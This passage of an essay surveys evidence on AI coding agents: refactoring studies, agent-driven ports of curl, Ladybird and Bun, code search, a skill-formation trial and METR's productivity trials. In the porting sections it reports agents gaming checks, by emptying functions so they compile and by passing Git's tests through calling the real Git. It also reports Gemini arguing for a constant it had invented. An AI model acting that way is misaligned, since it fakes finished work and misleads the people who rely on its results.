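Google built its system for particular migrations and had experts run it. Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Refactoring*, studied general-purpose agents in ordinary open-source Java projects. They collected 14,998 commits (saved sets of changes) made with agents such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, and used a detection program to find 51,412 refactorings in them. Refactoring was a stated aim of about a quarter of the commits.

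In those commits, agents made broadly the same mix of changes as people had in an earlier study. They tidied code inside functions somewhat more often (28% of refactorings, against 24% for people) and renamed variables about twice as often. The clearest effect came from refactorings that change both a function's interface and the code inside it, such as splitting a long function in two. These shortened Java classes by a median of about 15 lines.

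Horikawa and colleagues also counted "code smells", which are signs of poor design such as overlong functions or parts that depend on each other in a circle. The median commit removed none, though the average number of smells fell because a few commits removed many. They cite an older study in which fewer than 10% of human refactorings removed a smell and more than 30% added one. These results don't show that agents refactor worse than people, or that a typical refactoring by either has much benefit.

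Agents seldom refactored to remove duplicated code, which was the main purpose of 1.1% of their commits, against 13.7% for people. But an LLM inferred the agents' purposes from commit messages and other details, while the human figure comes from a survey of Microsoft developers, so some of the gap may come from the difference in method. The gap may also exist because developers asked the agents for routine cleanup.

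### Rewriting curl

Porting a whole program is a much bigger job. In November 2026 a version of curl and its library appeared in Rust, a language whose compiler rejects most code that misuses memory. Its creators said they had spent $8,600. By Stenberg's count, their agents had turned 185,000 lines of C into 340,000 lines of Rust in just over three weeks. He was amused and somewhat fascinated, and wished them luck, but he doesn't believe in rewrites.

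He points out that the agents started with a lot of help. AI companies had trained their models on curl's code for years, its documentation is very thorough, and thousands of tests check its behaviour. "Writing code once was never the big deal with software," he says. This help explains why the port was possible, but it doesn't make the method less useful to other people who have a well-tested program and want it in another language.

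Stenberg also says the port was out of date when it appeared. While the agents worked, curl's developers made over 300 commits, including about 200 bug fixes that the Rust version lacks, and he expects about 200 more fixes each month. Rewrites have always fallen behind in this way, but faster ones fall behind much less. At that rate, a rewrite that took a year would miss about 2,400 fixes. Stenberg accepts that the Rust version's creators could convert each new commit as it arrives, at about 11 a day. It is unclear whether anyone will keep paying for that, check the results and answer users' bug reports.

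curl has some experience of this. Stenberg (2024), in *dropping hyper*, explains why the project gave up an experiment that let curl use hyper, a Rust library for web traffic. Finishing the work needed somebody who was good at both languages, and almost none of curl's users wanted the result. Agents can now supply much of the skill in both languages, but they can't supply the demand.

His third objection concerns memory safety, the main reason for choosing Rust. He thinks a memory-safe language would most likely have prevented 14 (17%) of the 81 vulnerabilities that curl had confirmed so far in 2026. The count doesn't show how serious those 14 were, and a rewrite may introduce new vulnerabilities. The low share is a good argument against rewriting curl, but a program with more memory errors could gain far more from Rust.

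### Two ports by a program's own developers

Andreas Kling, the founder of the new web browser Ladybird, ported part of its JavaScript engine from C++ to Rust. This part turns a web page's JavaScript into bytecode, the simple instructions that the engine runs. In *Ladybird adopts Rust, with help from AI*, Kling (2026) says he chose what to port and in what order, and steered Claude Code and Codex with hundreds of small prompts. He then asked different models to look for mistakes. He finished about 25,000 lines of Rust in two weeks, and thinks the work would have taken him several months by hand.

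Kling required the new code's output to match the old code's byte for byte. The new code caused no new failures in 52,898 tests from the standard JavaScript suite or in 12,461 of Ladybird's own. He also browsed the web with both versions running together and compared their output for every script encountered. This can catch mistakes that a test suite misses, because real websites contain code that no test author thought of. Ladybird had its first alpha release only in November 2026, according to Willison (2026), so the port has had little everyday use.

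Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside the browser, has many more users, with more than 22 million downloads a month. It was written in the language Zig and had suffered from the kind of memory errors that Rust prevents. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Bun's creator ported its 535,496 lines of Zig in 11 days in May 2026. Sumner has an interest in the outcome, since Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and he used an unreleased Claude model for the port.

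Sumner spent three hours working out rules for the translation with Claude and tried them on three files. He then ran about 64 copies of Claude at once. For each piece of code, one copy wrote the Rust and at least two others looked for reasons it was wrong. Once all the code was written, it had about 16,000 compiler errors, which the agents worked through as a list. At one point they made functions compile by emptying them, and he had to tell the reviewing agents to reject such tricks. The agents then fixed the code until it passed Bun's test suite, which contains more than a million checks. The suite was written in TypeScript, so it didn't have to be changed to test the Rust version.

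The AI use would have cost about 165,000 dollars at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner estimates that the port would have taken three engineers a year by hand, about 100 times the engineering time that one person spent over 11 days. But he also says Bun would never have done it by hand and would have kept fixing the bugs one by one. The port therefore didn't save three engineer-years of work. Its net benefit is the value to Bun and its users of avoiding those bugs, minus the money and work spent on the port and the repairs that followed.

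Some of that benefit is measurable. The hosting company Prisma describes a memory-leaking script that passed 900 MiB after about 96 repetitions on the old version but peaked at roughly 118 MiB over 4,096 repetitions on the Rust version. Claude Code has run on the Rust version since June, and Sumner reports that "barely anyone noticed". He has also kept maintaining it, and *Bun v1.4.1* (Sumner, 2026) lists fixes for 202 issues in the September release.

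Kling and Sumner had an advantage over the people who rewrote curl, because they ran the projects they were porting. Sumner already had the users, and he could stop developing the Zig version as soon as the Rust one was ready, so he didn't have to keep up with a competing original.

### Can the tests be trusted?

In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Andrew Kelley (2026), who created Zig, asks, "What happened to the test suite being sufficient to catch everything?" He points out that Sumner relied on the test suite to show that a million new lines were safe, yet had ported Bun because it kept having bugs that the same suite hadn't prevented.

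Part of the answer is that a port has to meet a lower standard. If the tests miss an old bug and the port copies it, users are no worse off. But tests can also miss a new difference between the two versions, and by July Sumner knew of 19 faults the port had introduced, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. In one case, the Zig code added a file to a list inside an "assert", a statement that checks an assumption. Zig's version always runs, but the Rust statement that replaced it runs only in developers' test versions, so the released program never added the file and part of Bun's live-reloading feature broke.

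Kelley also argues that Bun could have made some of its other improvements in Zig, and that the real cure for bugs is for engineers to spend time on them. He is right that the Rust port shouldn't get credit for everything in the new release. The smaller program file, for example, came partly from separate work. Kelley had a long quarrel with Sumner and an obvious interest in Zig's reputation, but he does admit that he "didn't think the technology was there", which counts against him.

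Human review couldn't have covered the gap in the tests. The RavenDB developer estimates that a careful reviewer gets through 1,000 to 1,500 lines of simple code an hour, so reading the million lines the port added would take four to six months of full-time work. Sumner read a lot of the code himself, but mostly checked that the reviewing agents were doing their job. The RavenDB developer dismisses having one agent verify another as "turtles all the way down". That seems too strong, because Bun's reviewing agents found real memory errors in code that compiled and looked plausible.

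An agent can also pass a test without building what the test is meant to check. On the blog of the software company GitButler, Scott Chacon describes using agents to rewrite Git, the standard version control program, in Rust. Some agents passed Git's tests by calling the real Git. The tests also barely covered SHA-256, a newer method that Git can use to label its data, so the agents passed them without properly supporting it. Chacon found out when he tried the feature and it didn't work at all.

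In *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Gergely concludes that repeating Sumner's success requires an extremely thorough test suite, a motivated engineer who knows the program very well, and a willingness to spend a lot on AI without knowing how well it will work. The third condition is getting easier to meet, and he expects most projects to cost much less than Bun's, but many programs don't have a thorough enough test suite.

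### From porting to designing

In Fred Brooks's terms, a port is nearly all accidental difficulty. The old program already determines the essentials, such as which features to offer, how to handle malformed input, and which quirks to preserve because users rely on them. Brooks could therefore accept a hundredfold gain on a port and still deny that software development as a whole will get ten times faster. But the ports are evidence against the view that agents can handle only small pieces of code. Even Sumner didn't expect his port to work when he started.

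Easier porting also makes it less important to choose the right programming language at the start, because the choice can be reversed later. It used to commit a large project almost permanently. The programmer Mitchell Hashimoto, quoted in Willison (2026), concluded from Bun's port that the project could now move to almost any language in a week or two, and that even Rust is "expendable".

Other design decisions stay the same in a port. Kling deliberately kept the structure of the C++ code in his Rust code. But when Ladybird's developers replaced their regex engine, which searches text for patterns, they gave the new one a different structure, with an extra stage that leaves room for optimisation. Ladybird (2026) reports that the new engine is about six times faster on one benchmark. A faithful port would have kept the old structure and probably missed most of this speedup.

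The new engine did resemble a port in one way, though, because the JavaScript standard specifies what a regex should match and Ladybird's developers could import tests from the engines behind Chrome and Safari. Much new software is in a similar position. Bun aims to behave like Node.js, an older program for running JavaScript, and its developers report that version 1.4 passes 1,517 more of Node's own tests than version 1.3. Successful ports are fairly good evidence that agents can write new code when somebody has already defined the right behaviour and written tests for it.

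*Many coding tasks can be automated* advises programmers to use AI mainly for search and translation, and not to infer from success there that AI will succeed in fields where those tasks matter less. But the post also counts turning English into code as translation, which would include a good deal of new software. A clearer test is whether anyone can specify the right result in advance.

Curl began in 1996, when Daniel Stenberg wanted up-to-date exchange rates for a chat-room program and found a download tool of little more than 100 lines. He added support for new protocols when he found other sites with more currencies, and later added uploads. In 2000 he turned it into a library for other programs to use, and the programming language PHP was among the first to adopt it. An AI agent could have ported the 1996 tool perfectly and passed every test without suggesting any of these changes. Agents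 may be able to make such suggestions, but a successful port doesn't show whether the suggestions would be good.

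## Searching and explaining code

The other use that *Many coding tasks can be automated* recommends is search, which many sceptics accept before any other. A programmer may want to know where a program does something, what an error message means, or how to use a library that somebody else wrote. Dave Thomas, for example, uses AI to learn how to use such libraries.

Keyword search finds only text that matches the programmer's words. Suppose a shop's program refuses to cancel an order after the warehouse has packed it, and a new programmer wants to find the code responsible. A search for "cancel" might return 400 lines and miss the right one, because the check is named "isPastCutoff". With a coding agent, the programmer can ask the question in ordinary English. The agent runs several keyword searches, reads the matching files, follows the calls between functions, and answers with a file and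 line number.

Keyword search is still better when the programmer knows the exact name and needs every place that uses it. If an agent lists nine of the 12 places, its precision is 100% but its recall is only 75%, and the programmer can't tell from the list that three are missing.

The older way to investigate an error message was to paste it into a search engine and follow a link to Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions and vote on the answers. Those answers address someone else's similar problem, while an LLM can respond immediately about the programmer's own code. But on Stack Overflow, readers can see whether an answer worked for other people and anyone can correct it, whereas nobody else sees a mistake in a private chat with an LLM.

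### When a wrong answer is cheap

How much a wrong answer costs depends on what the programmer does with it. As an invented example, suppose that the documentation always gives the right answer but takes 15 minutes to search. Asking an LLM and trying its answer takes two minutes, and the LLM is right 80% of the time. If the programmer notices every wrong answer at once and then turns to the documentation, the average cost is

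2 + 0.2 × 15 = 5 minutes.

The LLM would save a little time even if it were right only one time in five. But suppose the programmer believes the wrong answers and builds on them, and each one takes ten hours to repair. If 20% of the answers are wrong, the average time is then 2 + 0.2 × 600 = 122 minutes. The LLM would have to be right about 98% of the time to be faster than the documentation.

A programmer can usually test a suggested fix for an error message quickly, by running the program again and seeing whether the error has gone. It is much harder to test an answer about whether two parts of a program can safely call the same function at the same time. If that answer is wrong, the program may still pass every test on the programmer's own computer, then fail months later when thousands of customers use it at once.

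### What developers say they do

Many developers seem to make this distinction. In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), 14,304 people answered a question about how far they trust AI's output at work:

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| When I can easily verify it | 48% |
| For many tasks, but not important decisions | 16% |
| For low-risk tasks only | 16% |
| For many tasks, including important decisions | 7% |
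| Not for most tasks | 12% |

Stack Overflow concludes that 87% of respondents have some trust in AI, a "huge increase" from 31% a year earlier, but the two surveys worded the question differently. A developer who trusts only answers that are easy to check could have counted as distrustful in 2025 and trusting in 2026 without changing their mind.

The growth in use is clearer. Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) reports that 44% of respondents used AI tools in 2023, 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025. They mostly use AI alongside older sources. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 83% searched online for answers and 70% asked AI. A smaller survey that Stack Overflow (2026) published in March found that only 1% used AI alone, while 58% combined it with technical documentation. Experienced developers still went to the documentation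 first.

In Stack Overflow's 2026 survey, 64% of respondents said they visited the site less for simple questions, though 16% visited more often to check the source of an AI answer. The true shift may be larger. As Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) points out, the company recruits respondents mainly through its own website, blog and email list, so people who have stopped using the site are less likely to take part.

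Programmers probably benefit from asking LLMs instead of using Stack Overflow for simple questions, which are often the easiest to check. But the switch could hurt everyone later, because LLMs draw on the answers people wrote on Stack Overflow. If programmers ask their questions in private, there will be fewer public answers about new libraries for people or models to learn from.

### When searching turns into writing

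In January 2026, Linus Torvalds published code for his hobby of building guitar pedals, including a Python program that visualizes audio samples. He says he knows Python less well than analog filters. In a note that Willison reproduces, he says he began with his usual method, "google and do the monkey-see-monkey-do". Then he "cut out the middle-man -- me" and let Google Antigravity, a coding agent, write the visualizer.

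Torvalds had been finding examples, copying them and changing them until they worked. The agent took over all these steps, so the search ended in a finished program. He probably lost little understanding, because people who copy code in an unfamiliar language often only half understand it.

This worked because he could see whether the picture made sense, and because nobody else depended on the program. A plausible picture can still be wrong. If the visualizer used the wrong scale, he might waste an evening adjusting a working pedal, but that is a small loss. Ewerlöf, who insists that people can't hand their understanding over to AI, lists personal software and proofs of concept among the few cases where nobody needs to read the code.

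Code that people must maintain is different because somebody will have to change it years later for reasons its author didn't foresee. To do that safely, they need to know what the program is for and why it works as it does. The software researcher Margaret-Anne Storey, quoted in Willison (2026), calls the loss of this knowledge "cognitive debt". She warns that even if AI writes clear code, the developers may no longer know how it carries out their intentions or how to change it.

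In a passage that Willison (2026) reproduces, Florian Herrengt describes a team trying for the fourth time to fix a bug. Somebody asks the person who worked on the feature where its data comes from. That person doesn't know, and asks Claude. It produces a long, confidently worded answer, and neither of them can tell whether it is true. LLMs are good at ordinary search questions like this one, but the project has become so convoluted that nobody on the team can easily check the answer.

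### Learning a library with and without AI

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested whether programmers learn less when AI helps them. Tamkin works at Anthropic and Shen did the research on a fellowship there, so they had no commercial reason to look for harm.

The researchers recruited 52 people who wrote Python at least once a week but had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. They randomly assigned 26 to work with a chat assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o and 26 to work without AI. The assistant could see a participant's code and would write the complete solution if asked. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to write a timer that printed every passing second while other functions ran, and a function that retrieved records and handled missing ones. The researchers told both groups to work as fast as possible. Afterwards everyone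 took a 14-question quiz, without AI, on debugging, reading code and the ideas behind Trio.

In the first pilot study, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. The researchers moved to another recruitment platform and used screen recordings to check that people followed the rules.

In the main study, the AI group took about 23 minutes on average and the group without AI about 25, a difference that could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.39). On the quiz, the AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic. Shen and Tamkin also give the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is 15 percentage points, not 17. The gap was 0.74 standard deviations (*p* = 0.01). If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of the same width, a random person from the group without AI would outscore a random AI user about 70% of the time.

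The gap was largest on the debugging questions. People without AI ran into more errors and had to resolve them alone, and Shen and Tamkin think this is how they learned to debug. The gap was smallest on reading code, but the quiz didn't measure how well an LLM helps someone understand code in front of them, because nobody could use AI while taking it.

Anthropic calls the participants "mostly junior", but more than half had been coding for at least seven years. People without AI scored higher on average at every level of experience.

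Goedecke, in *How does AI impact skill formation?*, questions whether the trial proves that AI makes people "slower and dumber", as some readers concluded. The trial doesn't prove that AI makes people slower. Everyone with AI finished in time, while four people without it did not. In the last pilot, with 20 people, AI users were significantly faster, partly because the others struggled with ordinary Python syntax unrelated to Trio. For the main study, the researchers gave everyone syntax hints. The hints made the study a better test of learning, but they also removed a difficulty that LLMs handle very well.

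### Asking for explanations or for code

The average hides large differences between AI users. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted participants by how they used the assistant:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
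| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it check or fix their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The 12 people who sought explanations averaged about 69%, roughly the same as people who worked without AI. The other 12 averaged about 33%. The seven who asked only about concepts used the LLM as a better kind of search, much as a sceptic might. They apparently learned about as much as people without AI and finished slightly sooner.

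This is encouraging, but the participants chose how to use the assistant. Somebody who wants to understand a library will ask more questions about it, and might score well with any tool. The groups are also tiny, and the 86% comes from two people. A trial could settle the matter by randomly assigning people either an assistant that only explains code or one that only writes it.

The quiz came straight after the tasks, so it can't show whether the gap lasts. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI-coding tools could be breaking the junior engineer pipeline*, reports a similar pattern in a University of New South Wales study, where students with AI scored higher but retained less. The field study *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) found a change in how newer cohorts practise but couldn't establish that AI had caused it. It relies on Shen and Tamkin's trial for causal evidence, so it doesn't independently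 confirm their result.

### Can experts lose what they know?

In his 2026 essay *Agentic Coding Is a Trap*, the developer Lars Faye argues that programmers need coding skill to supervise agents, but lose the skill they already have by relying on them. If he is right, expert review, which many people offer as the safeguard against AI's mistakes, will get worse as experts use AI more. A comparison of this month's output would not show that loss of skill.

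MPT Solutions' *Agentic Coding Isn't the Trap. Supervising From Your Head Is* (2026) accepts the studies that Faye cites but disagrees about the remedy. Faye recommends regular periods without LLMs. MPT Solutions proposes putting the knowledge into tests, automatic checks and logs of past mistakes, so that supervision depends less on what anyone remembers. Teams should probably do this, but these measures mostly guard against mistakes that somebody has already thought of. Bun's enormous test suite missed 19 faults in its Rust port. People still need enough skill to recognise a new kind of fault and write a test for it.

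Others think the answer lies in how people use the tools. In *Agentic Skill Decay*, Osmani (2026) says that most of his judgement came from thousands of small experiences, such as debugging failures and reviewing other people's code. Agents now let developers skip much of that work, and he warns early-career developers that "plausible code may arrive faster than your ability to judge it". He advises them to form a hypothesis before prompting, predict what might fail, ask the agent for explanations, and occasionally work through a problem by hand. The high scorers in Shen and Tamkin's trial did some of these things, though nobody has shown that this is why they scored well.

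Willison (2026) quotes an account of an industry retreat that takes a more optimistic view of beginners. According to the account, AI gets junior developers more quickly through the early period when they take more from a team than they contribute, and they use the tools better than senior developers do. The participants worried more about mid-level engineers hired during the boom years, who may never have learned the fundamentals. Juniors could well become productive sooner and still understand less. In the trial, the four people who had AI write everything finished fastest but scored 39%.

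Shen and Tamkin's result supports Faye only indirectly, because failing to learn a new library is different from forgetting how to debug. A direct test would have experienced programmers solve debugging problems without AI before and after a year of heavy agent use, and compare their results with those of similar programmers who had used agents less.

The loss also depends on whether anyone will still need to read code. Salvatore Sanfilippo already expects the newest models to find more errors in Redis's AI-written code than he will. If that becomes true of most software, programmers who are out of practice may lose little. But in Herrengt's story, the model can't find the bug, and neither can anyone left on the team.

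## The METR trial and its abandoned repeat

The people in Shen and Tamkin's trial were using a library for the first time. In early 2025, the evaluator METR instead tested experienced developers working on large projects they knew very well. These developers felt faster with AI but were actually slower. METR then started a second trial with newer tools but decided it couldn't rely on the data.

### Sixteen developers and 246 tasks

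Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) describe the first trial in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. They recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged more than 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards for contributions. Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and split up any they expected to take more than two hours. The developer then predicted how long each task would take with and without AI, and a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI for that task.

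When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and Anthropic's models Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR paid the developers $150 an hour, and they usually recorded their screens. The time they reported for each task included making any corrections that reviewers asked for. Some earlier studies had counted lines of code or submitted changes, which AI can increase without developers getting more done. METR's trial largely avoided that problem because developers chose their tasks before the coin toss.

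The developers finished 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without it. The table applies the results to a task that takes 100 minutes without AI.

| Source of the figure | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | 61 |
| Forecast by 54 machine learning experts | 62 |
| Developers' own forecast | 76 |
| Developers' own estimate afterwards | 80 |
| Measured | 119 |

The 95% confidence interval for a task that would take 100 minutes without AI runs from 102 to 139 minutes with it, an increase of 2% to 39%. The trial is therefore fairly good evidence that AI slowed these developers down, but poor evidence of how much.

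The 19% is an adjusted figure. On a simple comparison of averages, tasks with AI allowed took 34% longer, but the coin had given AI slightly harder tasks. Developers had predicted that those would take 116 minutes without AI, against 106 for the others. Correcting for that difference alone reduces 34% to about 22%. Becker and colleagues made the correction with a regression,

log *T* = *α* + *βA* + *δ* log *F* + *ε*,

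where *T* is the time a task took, *A* is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise, *F* is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, and *ε* is random variation. The change in time due to AI is e^*β* − 1. The logarithms keep a few very long tasks from dominating the result, and *β* came out at about 0.17, or 19% more time.

The developers had a reasonable idea of which tasks would take long. Their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, both with AI and without it. But they were wrong about how AI would affect those times, and they were still wrong after using it for weeks.

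### Why AI slowed them down

Becker and colleagues looked into 20 possible explanations and found evidence for five. One is over-optimism. The developers were free to stop using AI whenever it slowed them down, but they didn't know that it was doing so.

Another explanation is that the developers knew their projects so well that they needed little help. The slowdown was larger on tasks they rated themselves expert at, and they reported that AI helped most with unfamiliar things. One estimated that it saved him three hours the first time he worked with Git hooks, scripts that run when a developer saves or shares changes. The projects were also big and complicated, which made mistakes more likely, and AI lacked knowledge that nobody had written down, such as which odd-looking line of code had to stay because of old data.

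AI was also unreliable, and developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions. Every developer said they had to change AI-written code, and three-quarters said they read every line of it. In the screen recordings METR analysed, developers with AI spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output and another 4% waiting for it.

Some obvious objections to the trial are weak. The developers used models that were current at the time. Those who used similar editors with and without AI still took 24% longer with it, so an unfamiliar editor probably didn't cause the slowdown. METR found only three cases of forbidden AI use in 54 recordings. Hourly pay gave developers no reason to hurry, but that applied both with and without AI.

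It is less clear whether practice would have helped. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, and they were slowed down about as much as the others. The one developer with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience did get faster with AI, which enthusiasts can fairly cite. But Becker and colleagues note that someone who relies on AI may also become slower without it, which would make AI look better in the comparison. They warn that all these subgroup comparisons are too small to be conclusive.

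### A participant's account

Domenic Denicola took part in the trial by working on jsdom, a project of about a million lines that imitates much of a web browser in JavaScript. He has maintained it since 2012. Over several weekends in March and April 2025, he spent 31 hours on 19 tasks and was allowed to use AI on nine of them.

Two of those nine tasks took far longer than he expected. Speeding up a slow test suite took more than four hours instead of 30 minutes, and writing a large batch of tests took four hours and 20 minutes instead of one hour. He wondered at first whether METR had just been unlucky. But some of his estimates without AI were also far off, in both directions, and he decided to trust an average over 246 tasks more than his own sense of what might have happened.

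The agent didn't follow jsdom's conventions even when the neighbouring files were full of examples, so he kept checking its work and rewriting his instructions. Eventually it would produce three or four good tests in a row, then go wrong in some bizarre way, and he had to start again. Google's Gemini kept adding a constant that isn't in the web standard, and generated arguments for it when he objected. He thought the style problems would hardly have mattered on a small new project.

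He found some repetitive tasks more engaging with AI because getting the agent to do everything became a kind of game. That may help explain why developers felt faster than they were, since time spent on dull work can seem shorter when the work is more enjoyable. After the trial, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor, so they evidently got some benefit from it. Some said that working with AI took less effort, though others noticed no difference.

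Denicola didn't think the agents would stay this limited. He expected to gain more by writing detailed descriptions of all nine tasks and giving them to nine agents at once. The trial wasn't designed to measure the gains from working that way.

Most of the work took place in February and March 2025, when Claude Code had only just appeared as a preview. A year later, Jarred Sumner's agents ported half a million lines of Bun in 11 days. The 19% slowdown is therefore no guide to what the tools do now. Becker and colleagues themselves thought that similar developers might soon see a significant speed-up. The gap between felt and measured speed may have changed less, because it depends on people's judgement as well as the tools, but nobody has shown that it is the same size today.

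### The repeat

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, including agents such as Claude Code and Codex. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones from a wider range of projects supplied more than 800 tasks. METR now paid developers $50 an hour. METR (2026) published the estimates in February but called them an unreliable signal.

| Developers | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
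|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | 19% longer | 2% longer to 39% longer |
| Repeat, 10 of the original developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Repeat, 47 new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both of the repeat's confidence intervals include zero change. Narrower intervals wouldn't have settled the question either, because the trial was losing the people and tasks that AI probably helped most.

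More developers than before turned METR down because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. One of the original participants was torn between wanting to help and liking AI too much. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided any task that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours without it.

Leaving tasks out of the trial can hide a large saving. Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Eight take two hours each with or without AI, and the other two each take 20 hours by hand and two hours with AI. All ten would take 56 hours by hand and 20 with AI, a saving of 64%. If the developer submits only the eight, the trial will show no saving. The coin toss makes the tasks done with AI comparable to those done without it, but it can't correct for tasks the developer never submitted.

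The other problems that METR reported don't all push the same way:

| What happened | Likely effect on the estimated benefit of AI |
|---|---|
| Developers with high hopes for AI declined to take part | Too low |
| Participants held back tasks they wanted AI for | Too low |
| Lower pay made it easier to refuse or hold tasks back | Too low |
| Some participants didn't finish tasks once the coin had ruled out AI | Too low, if these were the hardest to do by hand |
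| Participants did other work while an agent ran | Either way, depending on how they counted the time |
| The finished work differed in quality, tests or documentation | Too low if AI's version was better, too high if it was worse |
| Participants picked tasks that suited AI | Too high, if those tasks were worth less |

The last row also applies to the invented example. If the developer would never have spent 40 hours doing those two tasks by hand, counting 36 hours as saved overstates the value of AI.

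METR thought its estimates were probably a lower bound on the true effect, and that developers were probably getting more speed from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier. It also thought the selection affected only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the error.

A sceptic could object that this reasoning relies on the developers' expectations, which were badly wrong in the first trial. If the people who refuse to work without AI are mistaken about how much it helps them, losing them needn't bias the result. And the 69% who kept Cursor show that people can prefer a tool that slows them down. But there is some evidence against this objection. TFD (2026) reanalysed the repeat's data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* and estimated a speed-up of 6% overall, but 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. The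 developers seem to have had some idea this time of where AI would help more, so the tasks they held back were probably ones where it saved more time. The gains within the trial were still modest, with an estimated speed-up of only 25% for the developer who gained most.

The first trial may have had a mild form of the same problem. Another participant said afterwards he had held back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. If others did the same, the 19% slowdown may somewhat understate how useful AI was in early 2025.

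### What METR has measured since

METR has not published another trial comparing developers with and without AI. One of its ideas for a new design was to give everybody the same task, so that nobody could choose which tasks to submit. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 30, 2026) describes a pilot of this design. Participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a model-training script. METR randomly gave them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

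Nobody had to work without AI, so keen users had less reason to refuse. But this also means the pilot can't show how much either model helps compared with working by hand. If Opus 4.6 saved time on this task, Fable 5 saved a good deal more. The pilot also covered only one task, making a script faster, where timing the script shows at once whether the change worked. Many programming tasks have no such automatic check.

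METR has also gone back to asking people how much AI helps them. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. When METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the median answers ranged from 1.4 to two times, depending on the wording. METR expects answers about speed to be higher because AI leads people to take on tasks that are quick but not very important, such as building an interactive dashboard for their data.

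METR warns that these answers may not match reality. Only about 2% of the people it emailed took part. Seven respondents put their gain in value at ten times or more on at least two questions. METR could see public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's staff reported smaller gains than any other group, perhaps because they remembered the first trial, though that memory may have led them to underestimate their gains. Looking back, respondents thought AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when it was slowing down the 16 developers in METR's first trial. The respondents were different people answering a different question, but the discrepancy is a reason to be careful with the figure for 2026.

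Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, uses an economic model based on code output to estimate that coding agents have made Anthropic's researchers about 2.5 times as productive, but notes that others at METR disagree. METR's other recent results concern the models more than the people using them. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) covers time horizons, the lengths of task that models complete half the time, which don't measure how much faster a developer becomes.

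### Quoting the trials too broadly

Sceptics often claimed more for the first trial than it could support. Fortune wrote that it "challenges the dominant narrative of AI driving a workplace efficiency boost", a broad conclusion to draw from 16 open-source developers. In one online discussion, a commenter argued that AI would probably slow down everyone except incompetent programmers doing routine work. One of the researchers wrote elsewhere in the same discussion that they definitely didn't claim that AI slows programmers down in general. Becker and colleagues had listed a general slowdown among the things their evidence doesn't show, and said their results were consistent with large gains on small new projects or in unfamiliar code.

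James Bennett uses the trial to warn against trusting programmers' impressions. That use is much easier to defend, because the old tools and unusual projects don't matter much for that purpose.

Enthusiasts made the opposite mistake with the repeat. In *METR’s developer productivity research* (2026), Rob Bowley warned about posts which claimed that METR had now found an 18% productivity boost. That figure comes from only ten developers, its interval includes a slowdown, and METR had said that the data were unreliable. The same posts could as easily have quoted the 4% for the 47 new developers. METR's remark about a lower bound doesn't rescue the 18% either, because it concerns the bias from selection, and chance could still have made the estimate too high. (The arithmetic is wrong too. Taking 18% less time means getting 1/0.82, or about 1.22, times as much done per hour, so the posts understated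 the figure they were exaggerating.)

Bowley himself overstates the case when he says developers are now so reliant on AI that they won't work without it. Some developers refused to join the repeat trial, but 57 took part.

People can also underestimate how much AI speeds them up. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) contrasts the first METR trial with an earlier trial of GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, in which freelance programmers all built the same simple web server. Those with Copilot finished 56% faster but estimated their gain at only about 35%. A sceptic therefore can't correct enthusiasts' reports by subtracting a fixed amount.

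### A rule for deciding whether a tool pays

Glyph Lefkowitz proposed a way to do the sum in *The Futzing Fraction* (2025), named after the time people spend fiddling with a tool to get a usable answer. He divides the cost of one attempt by the time it can be expected to save:

(*W* + *I* + *C* + *E*) / (*P* × *H*)

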